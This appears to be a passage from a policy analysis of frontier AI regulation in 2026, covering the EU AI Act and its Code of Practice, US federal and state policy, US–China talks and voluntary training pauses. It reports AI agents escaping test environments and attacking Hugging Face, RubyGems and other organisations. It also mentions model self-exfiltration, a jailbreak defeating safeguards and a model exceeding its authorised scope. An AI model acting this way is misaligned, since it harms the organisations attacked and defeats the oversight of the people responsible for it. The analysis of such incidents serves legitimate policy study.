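xAI's choice is a small clue to what companies thought the chapters would cost. The safety chapter is the only one that could require a developer to withhold a model, yet xAI objected to the other two, which affect its access to training data and its trade secrets. It may have thought that it would never have to withhold a model, or that it would have enough control over the decision.

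### When a signatory must hold a model back

Signatories to the safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If a company finds during development that a risk is unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must reduce the risk before proceeding. If the safeguards are inadequate at launch, it must keep the model off the market or restrict its use. A company may also have to recall a model already on sale, for instance if users discover a jailbreak that defeats its main protection.

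The promise goes further than SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, because it also applies during development. It resembles the commitment to pause that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. Anthropic had already signed the Code by then, so it had made a similar promise to a regulator.

However, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or users get round the safeguards. A company that set its tiers high could go for years without having to delay anything.

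The AI Office can challenge that choice. It receives the company's framework and its report on each model, and it can evaluate the model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require further safeguards. It can also restrict or withdraw a model even if the company considers the risk acceptable. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has suggested that some companies' warnings about their own systems may be marketing. But she added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

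The chapter has no clause like OpenAI's that would let a company lower its safeguards because a rival has been careless. It allows a lighter assessment if a model is at least as safe as an earlier one, which could in principle be a competitor's. But the earlier model must have gone through a full assessment, and the company needs detailed knowledge of it, so a careless rival's model probably wouldn't qualify. A company that improves its methods can make the duties stricter for others, because the chapter calls for state-of-the-art methods and the improvement may change what the AI Office expects of them.

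A company might still define acceptable risk by comparison with its competitors, arguing that its model adds little danger because people can already get similar help from a rival's. The AI Office would then have to decide whether this justified the release. If it accepted the argument, the Code would have much the same weakness as the companies' own policies, since one careless release could lower the standard for everyone.

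Chatham House, a London research institute, considers the Code vulnerable to geopolitical pressure because it is non-binding and highly contested. A signatory could leave the Code, though it would still have to comply with the Act. The Act requires companies to mitigate systemic risks but does not say they must withhold a model whenever the risk is unacceptable. A company that left could therefore dispute how much mitigation the Act requires, and the Commission would have to win that dispute before it could use the Act to keep the model off the market.

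### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now request documents, gain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer might accept such a fine if breaking the rules gave it a large enough lead. Having to withdraw a model could cost it far more, and that loss has no cap.

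The European Commission described informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, which began in 2025, as a first tool of choice and said this would not change in August. The dialogues may help a company that wants to comply, but they give little leverage over one that doesn't.

Within weeks, the AI Office took formal action, sending its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their heavier duties. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26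 August.) More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model.

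By November all the companies had replied, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists. But on 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

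News outlets had been calling this an investigation since October, although the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open them against both companies as early as that month (Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026)). At that point the Commission had not announced a fine or required anyone to withhold a model, and its enforcement had mainly required companies to take time to answer questions.

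Four months is too short to judge the AI Office by its fines, but its size is a reason for doubt. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has to judge each company's definition of acceptable risk, and with too few experts it would depend on the companies' own explanations.

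### Incidents that companies may not have to report

The AI Office also depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI. The European duty seemed to work in July 2026, when OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had attacked Hugging Face. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and LawAI argues that the report to the AI Office was partly luck, because the AI Act may not have required it either.

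The first problem is the definition of a "serious incident". Legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that helps a doctor make a diagnosis, and did not adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models. An incident counts if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
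- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI thinks the attack on Hugging Face could plausibly count only as harm to property. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. The Code has similar wording and sets a deadline of five days for a first report. One example is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, so the reporting duty would cover the attack on Hugging Face. That interpretation fits the duty's purpose, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

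The second problem is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. An OpenAI model not intended for release played the main role in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident within the Act, including the unreleased model's role. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for saying nothing.

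A Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers take a narrower view and believe the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The formal proceedings could lead to a court ruling on the question.

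There is some evidence of underreporting. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI says OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Clearer wording would not help companies report incidents they have not noticed.

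LawAI recommends that the AI Office clarify that the reporting duty covers attacks by models and some near misses. It also wants reports about internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though it is unsure whether current law allows this. It suggests rewarding companies for reporting, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. Such protection would probably produce more reports, but it would weaken the penalty for letting the incident happen. A compromise would be to protect only companies that report promptly and had followed their own safeguards.

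The gap matters for coordination because a company that reports every incident attracts questions, bad publicity and possibly an investigation, while a rival that interprets the duty narrowly avoids them and can also claim to have followed the law. Until a court or the AI Office settles what the duty means, the company that discloses less has a slight advantage.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

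While the experts were drafting the Code, European leaders grew more worried about economic growth. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the Commission. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States and China in technology and needed up to €800 billion of extra investment a year. He partly blamed overlapping rules, including inconsistencies between the AI Act and data-protection law, which he thought especially hurt small companies.

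Companies used the same argument against the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose duties took effect on schedule in August. Mistral signed the Code anyway. In September Draghi asked to pause only the high-risk rules.

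Chatham House attributes the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and the desire for growth. It reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. The Trump administration also objected to European technology rules on trade grounds.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its changes to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

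| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
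| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The delays applied to companies that make or use AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, not to developers of general-purpose models as such. If OpenAI sold a tool for screening job applicants, the delay would apply to the tool but not to the model inside it. The ban on sexual images added a restriction, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

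The outcome is encouraging for safety research that depends on coordination. The EU's duties on frontier developers survived a determined effort to reduce regulation, and enforcement started on the date legislators had set. In California and New York, by contrast, governors had the most demanding provisions removed before the laws took effect.

But the general-purpose rules may have survived because they were easier to keep in place. They applied to a small number of companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules would have affected thousands of European businesses. The technical standards those businesses needed for compliance were also late, whereas model developers already had the Code. And the leading developers had agreed to most of its steps, so removing the duties would have saved them relatively little.

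The EU has therefore shown that it can keep rivals under common duties of testing, reporting and security, at least while those duties are a small burden. It is uncertain whether the EU could also make them accept a long delay, because that would depend on a power the Commission has never used. If the Commission told an American developer to withdraw its best model, the developer would object, as would European businesses that rely on the model and, very probably, the US government.

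## National competition, federal policy and talks between states

President Trump's main objection to slowing AI development is that it would hold back American companies while Chinese ones caught up. The game between two developers partly supports this, because a penalty that applied to only one company left its foreign rival better off. Trump's administration has used the argument against state laws, mandatory federal testing and the developers' own calls for a slowdown. Yet in June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models so abruptly that the company switched them off for every customer.

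### From Biden's order to "brakes"

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to notify the government before training models that used very large amounts of computing power and to share their red-teaming results. The order put little burden on developers because it required them to report but did not require any particular result. Trump rescinded it at the start of his term in January 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.

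The next month, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit of governments in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 federal policy actions. In the text that Chiang reproduces, the three officials who introduced the plan called it "our roadmap to victory" in the AI race. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, told reporters that there was a global competition to lead in AI and the United States should win it, according to CIO Dive.

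On 12 September 2026 Amodei argued that developers should pace their progress so that safety work could keep up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that the government could introduce guardrails but named none. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

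### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of this policy think the country with the most capable AI will gain economic and military power, so losing the lead could harm Americans more than the accidents that safety rules would prevent. An American law can't make a developer in Hangzhou delay a model it sells at home. If the law delayed American models, customers around the world could switch to Chinese ones, which would pose the same dangers and which the United States would have less power to influence. Trump adds that winning would itself help deal with the risks.

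They also object to the number of rules. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, warning against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption, in which a federal law displaces state ones, would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

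The fear of Chinese competition has some basis. By June 2026, Chinese open-source models were much cheaper than some of the most powerful American models and almost as capable. Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls* (2026) reports that technology executives and investors worried that the suspension of Anthropic's models had given Chinese developers valuable time. Amodei accepts part of the argument. He opposes a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

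### How much delay a lead allows

Amodei replies that a country with a lead can give up some of it to work on safety. He thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post about his essay of 30 November. He would protect that lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stopping people there from using data centres remotely. He also wants stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He thinks these controls would leave American companies room to develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

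Whether there is enough room depends on how much a safety measure delays progress. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. The developer could continue its research with older models during the wait, so it would lose less than 90 days of progress. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 90 days of work with older models would equal 75 days with the new one (90 ÷ 1.2), a loss of 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the loss would be 45 days.

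A six-month lead can easily absorb one 15-day delay. But if a company trained four such models a year, it would lose 60 days annually, and the lead would disappear in about three years if Chinese developers kept up their pace. Each wait would also set the company back further as AI does more of the research, which is when Amodei thinks waiting would be most useful. But some Chinese developers may depend on distilling American models, and if so, slower American progress would slow them too.

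These numbers are only illustrative, and Amodei, who estimated the lead, wants both the delay and the export controls. Even so, rivalry is a much stronger argument against long or permanent safety costs than against a delay of a few weeks. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers bear no safety costs, but China already requires them to report incidents involving general-purpose AI.

### Preemption and Utah's HB 286

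In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use Trump's budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the provision 99 to 1 on 1 July. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. A second attempt to displace state laws, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

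Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and financial pressure. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

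The administration had already intervened in Utah. HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, set much the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days, and have a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors might foreseeably use. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

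A committee of Utah's House of Representatives approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) concludes that the letter helped stop it.

Apart from the child protection plan and the right to sue, these duties closely resembled those the leading developers already had under SB 53, so Utah's bill would have added little to their safety costs and done little to help Chinese rivals. The White House seems to have objected to any state regulation of frontier developers. But its influence had limits. Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a June Republican primary against a sitting state senator, and Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law that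 the industry had asked him to veto.

### A voluntary testing period

The White House wanted access to powerful models before their public release. In May 2026 it drafted an executive order that would let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted to cut this period to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

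On 21 May Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead, according to PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports a more mundane explanation from people familiar with the plans, that several chief executives could not attend.

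Trump signed a similar order on 2 June, with a maximum of 30 days. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability is strong enough for the order to apply. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* explicitly rules out requiring developers to get a licence or permission before releasing a model.

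The government had cut the suggested delay by two-thirds and left companies free to refuse it. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. But the law firm Crowell & Moring considered it the most far-reaching federal move into the AI market so far, because Biden's order had not encouraged developers to hand over the models themselves. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the arrangement was really voluntary, and ten days later the government gave developers a reason to doubt it too.

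### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had just released. The order applied to those inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone.

The government therefore required only part of the suspension and did not order a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). But according to S&P Global (2026), Anthropic could not easily separate American from foreign users at that scale. Serving only American companies would not have solved the problem either, because many employ foreign nationals. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may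 also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the practical difficulty is enough to explain the shutdown.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the order gave no specific details, but the company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, in the demonstration it reviewed, the jailbreak was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

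Reddie reports that officials had received the information from an Amazon researcher through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it and said the law did not require them to.

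On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

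OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of approved partners. Altman said he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

These events weaken the claim that rivalry with China makes any costly delay politically impossible, since the administration accepted one when it saw a threat to national security. But it did not get competing companies to share the cost. Anthropic lost its best products while competitors kept selling models that, according to Anthropic, could do what had alarmed the government. The Commerce Department acted through a private letter and published no standard that other companies could have followed to avoid the same treatment.

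The legal basis is also uncertain. Export controls usually apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border, but Anthropic's customers use a model that stays on the company's servers. The government can treat access by a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", but Reddie considers it debatable whether this rule covers a hosted model.

Kessler told the committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process. A developer might therefore accept a 30-day test to avoid a longer suspension. In the game, the penalty comes from the threat of export controls, since the order itself carries none. The threat's effect depends on whether companies expect the government to use those controls consistently. Anthropic already had reasons to doubt that, because its relations with the administration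 were poor and the government had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February.

### Federal bills and Amodei's five principles

Congress began with a proposal to limit state AI laws in exchange for federal safety duties. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating how developers build models for three years, while still letting them regulate how people use AI. It would also have required the largest frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors every six months.

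These audits would have been much more frequent than the yearly ones that California dropped from SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could have cost $30 million. However, the audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Unions and several advocacy groups opposed the limits on states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

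Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into smaller bills. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July, contains the rules for developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing their own new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports.

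On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The original clause could have kept state rules on outside checking from going beyond the federal standard. With a floor, a state could go further, and a company that wanted to sell the same model nationwide would probably follow the strictest state's rules. That makes a single national rule much less attractive to the industry.

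Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block the release of models with unacceptable risks. In June, Amodei proposed this power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with safeguards against political favouritism. He also proposed mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, comparing frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before carrying passengers.

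The company circulated a draft bill along these lines in October. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the bill would displace certain state laws, and describes this as contradicting Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic could answer that its bill would be that strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

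Amodei went further on 30 November, when he set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators, outside experts with access close to an employee's, would work inside the companies.
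4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones, and a regulator could extend the wait.
5. The government could stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards.

In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes the CEO comparing the waiting period to a "control rod" that keeps AI research from accelerating out of control. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, with an exemption for safety research. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is a rare direct indication of how much longer a developer would wait if the law also bound its rivals.

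The fifth principle could be far more burdensome than the fourth, because the delay would be open-ended. It resembles the pause that Anthropic removed from its policy in February, but a public authority would enforce it and rivals would face the same limit.

| Proposal in 2026 | Most demanding provision | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Outside audits every six months | States could not regulate how developers build models for three years |
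| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent review and incident reports | States could not add new duties in the areas covered |
| FRONTIER Act, November summary | Full text not yet published | More protective laws would survive |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Federal power to block dangerous releases | Some would lose their force |
| Amodei's principles, November | Power to stop training until safeguards catch up | Stricter laws would survive |

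Some legislators consider even the last of these too weak. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Their bill would impose the largest safety cost, since developers could never build the systems it covers, but it would not by itself stop a foreign rival from building them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In September, Sacks, who had left the White House, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help established companies at the expense of newer ones. He told developers who found their unreleased models frightening to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also suggested that they wanted to limit their liability for damage their products caused.

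Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar criticism of Amodei's five principles. He argued that large developers can afford "armies of lawyers" and would help write the rules that newcomers later had to follow. He also thought Amodei had given too little attention to how officials with the power to block a model would behave. Anthropic's own experience in June makes this a serious concern.

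The accusation of regulatory capture is strongest against rules with a fixed cost. An audit that costs OpenAI a trivial share of its revenue could be a burden for a newcomer. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by setting lighter duties for smaller developers and exempting companies that train only less powerful models. The accusation is weaker against a waiting period, because the company with the best new model has the most to lose by waiting while its rivals catch up. Trump argued that strong regulation would drive the companies asking for it "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A single rule is unlikely to both protect the leading companies and ruin them, though weak rules might do the first and strong rules the second.

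Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to delay its own model, and Anthropic had already postponed training its next one when Amodei published his principles. But a company that slows down by itself does not make its rivals safer, and the game showed why a developer might want a rule that binds every developer. A company can therefore profit from a regulation that also makes the public safer.

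His point about liability is a better argument for leaving the matter to companies. If they expected to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a much stronger reason to be careful without a new law. But courts usually award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Amodei's proposal also keeps developers liable even if they comply with the new rules, which counts against the suspicion that he wants protection from lawsuits.

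### What a Democratic House could change

Democrats won a majority in the House of Representatives in November 2026 and will take control in January. Obernolte had hoped for a December floor vote on a combined AI bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

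The new majority will choose which bills reach the House floor and can summon company executives to hearings. It can also block any federal law that would displace stricter state ones. Trahan's revised bill is therefore a more likely starting point than the June draft. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had already promised to make AI a priority for his party, according to Mundo Now's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026).

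In the near term, the House is better placed to protect the states' power to regulate than to impose new costs on developers through a waiting period or a power to block models. To become law, a bill imposing those costs would also need the Senate's approval and Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Democrats might attach safety duties to a defence or spending bill that he wanted to sign, though opponents of state laws tried that method in 2025 and failed.

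### Summits and the US–China dialogue

A federal law could not remove the fear of foreign competition unless other governments imposed similar costs. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories, which included the United States and China, did not agree on any limits for developers. At Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to cooperate on testing and on defining severe risks, while the companies made the voluntary promises described earlier.

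The later summits gave less attention to catastrophic risk. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The programme of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 concentrated on spreading AI's economic and social benefits. None of the four summits created a treaty or a body that could penalise a developer for neglecting safety.

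Talks between the United States and China, the two countries most important to the argument from rivalry, began to produce results in 2026. Trump visited China in May and invited President Xi Jinping to Washington in September. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

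The incident channel could still help prevent retaliation. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese network, the US government could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack. Regular talks could also help each government learn what the other considers dangerous. But as announced, the arrangement does not require developers in either country to test, delay or limit a model, so it does not change what they lose by neglecting safety.

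An agreement that absorbed large safety costs would need a way to check compliance, which would be especially difficult for models that a company uses only internally. Export controls also complicate negotiations because they could either give China a reason to accept limits in return for access to chips or convince it that the United States wants to slow only its rivals. Amodei has called for both stricter controls and negotiations with authoritarian governments, so his plan depends on the first reaction.

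The British prime minister has also called for a global pact on AI. Britain could contribute its experience of testing frontier models, but it has no power over what developers do in the United States or China. A pact would remove the fear of losing ground to a foreign rival only if both governments joined and each could check that the other was complying.

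## The pauses and delays of 2026

No law or treaty made rival developers delay their models together in 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI each held back training or releases several times. These delays show what a frontier developer will give up when no rule requires it to. They are also a rough test of coordination, because if competition keeps companies from slowing down, they should find it easier to slow down once a rival has promised to do the same.

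### What the companies held back

The first and longest delay was Anthropic's. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic announced the model in April but called it too dangerous for the public. The company acted on its own judgement of the danger, not in response to an incident. It kept selling its Opus models during the delay, and by May customers were using a new one, Opus 4.7. From April, outsiders knew that Mythos existed and could see that it was not on general sale, but for the earlier months they have only Anthropic's account.

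In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards whatever succeeds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in this training for models the company was preparing to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, so customers would hardly have noticed a pause. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour in the attack, but not OpenAI's training schedule.

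Anthropic cut back more narrowly that summer, after disclosing that its own models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Training as a whole continued. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a METR investigation which found that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. METR had access to internal data, so this is a rare case of an outsider documenting what a company was doing around the time of a pause.

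By 25 September OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, and promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI later cited the pause as a costly decision taken for safety, but News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) gives no end date for it. Customers could not have worked out for themselves how long the pause lasted, because products already on sale remain available when training stops.

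OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Outsiders could confirm that the model was not released but had to rely on OpenAI and its staff for the reason. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That would make it a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back.

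### Anthropic's delay of its next model

By Anthropic's own account, no incident prompted its last delay of the year. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph of Amodei's 30 November essay. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection for model weights than it could then provide. It therefore postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the leading American companies are.

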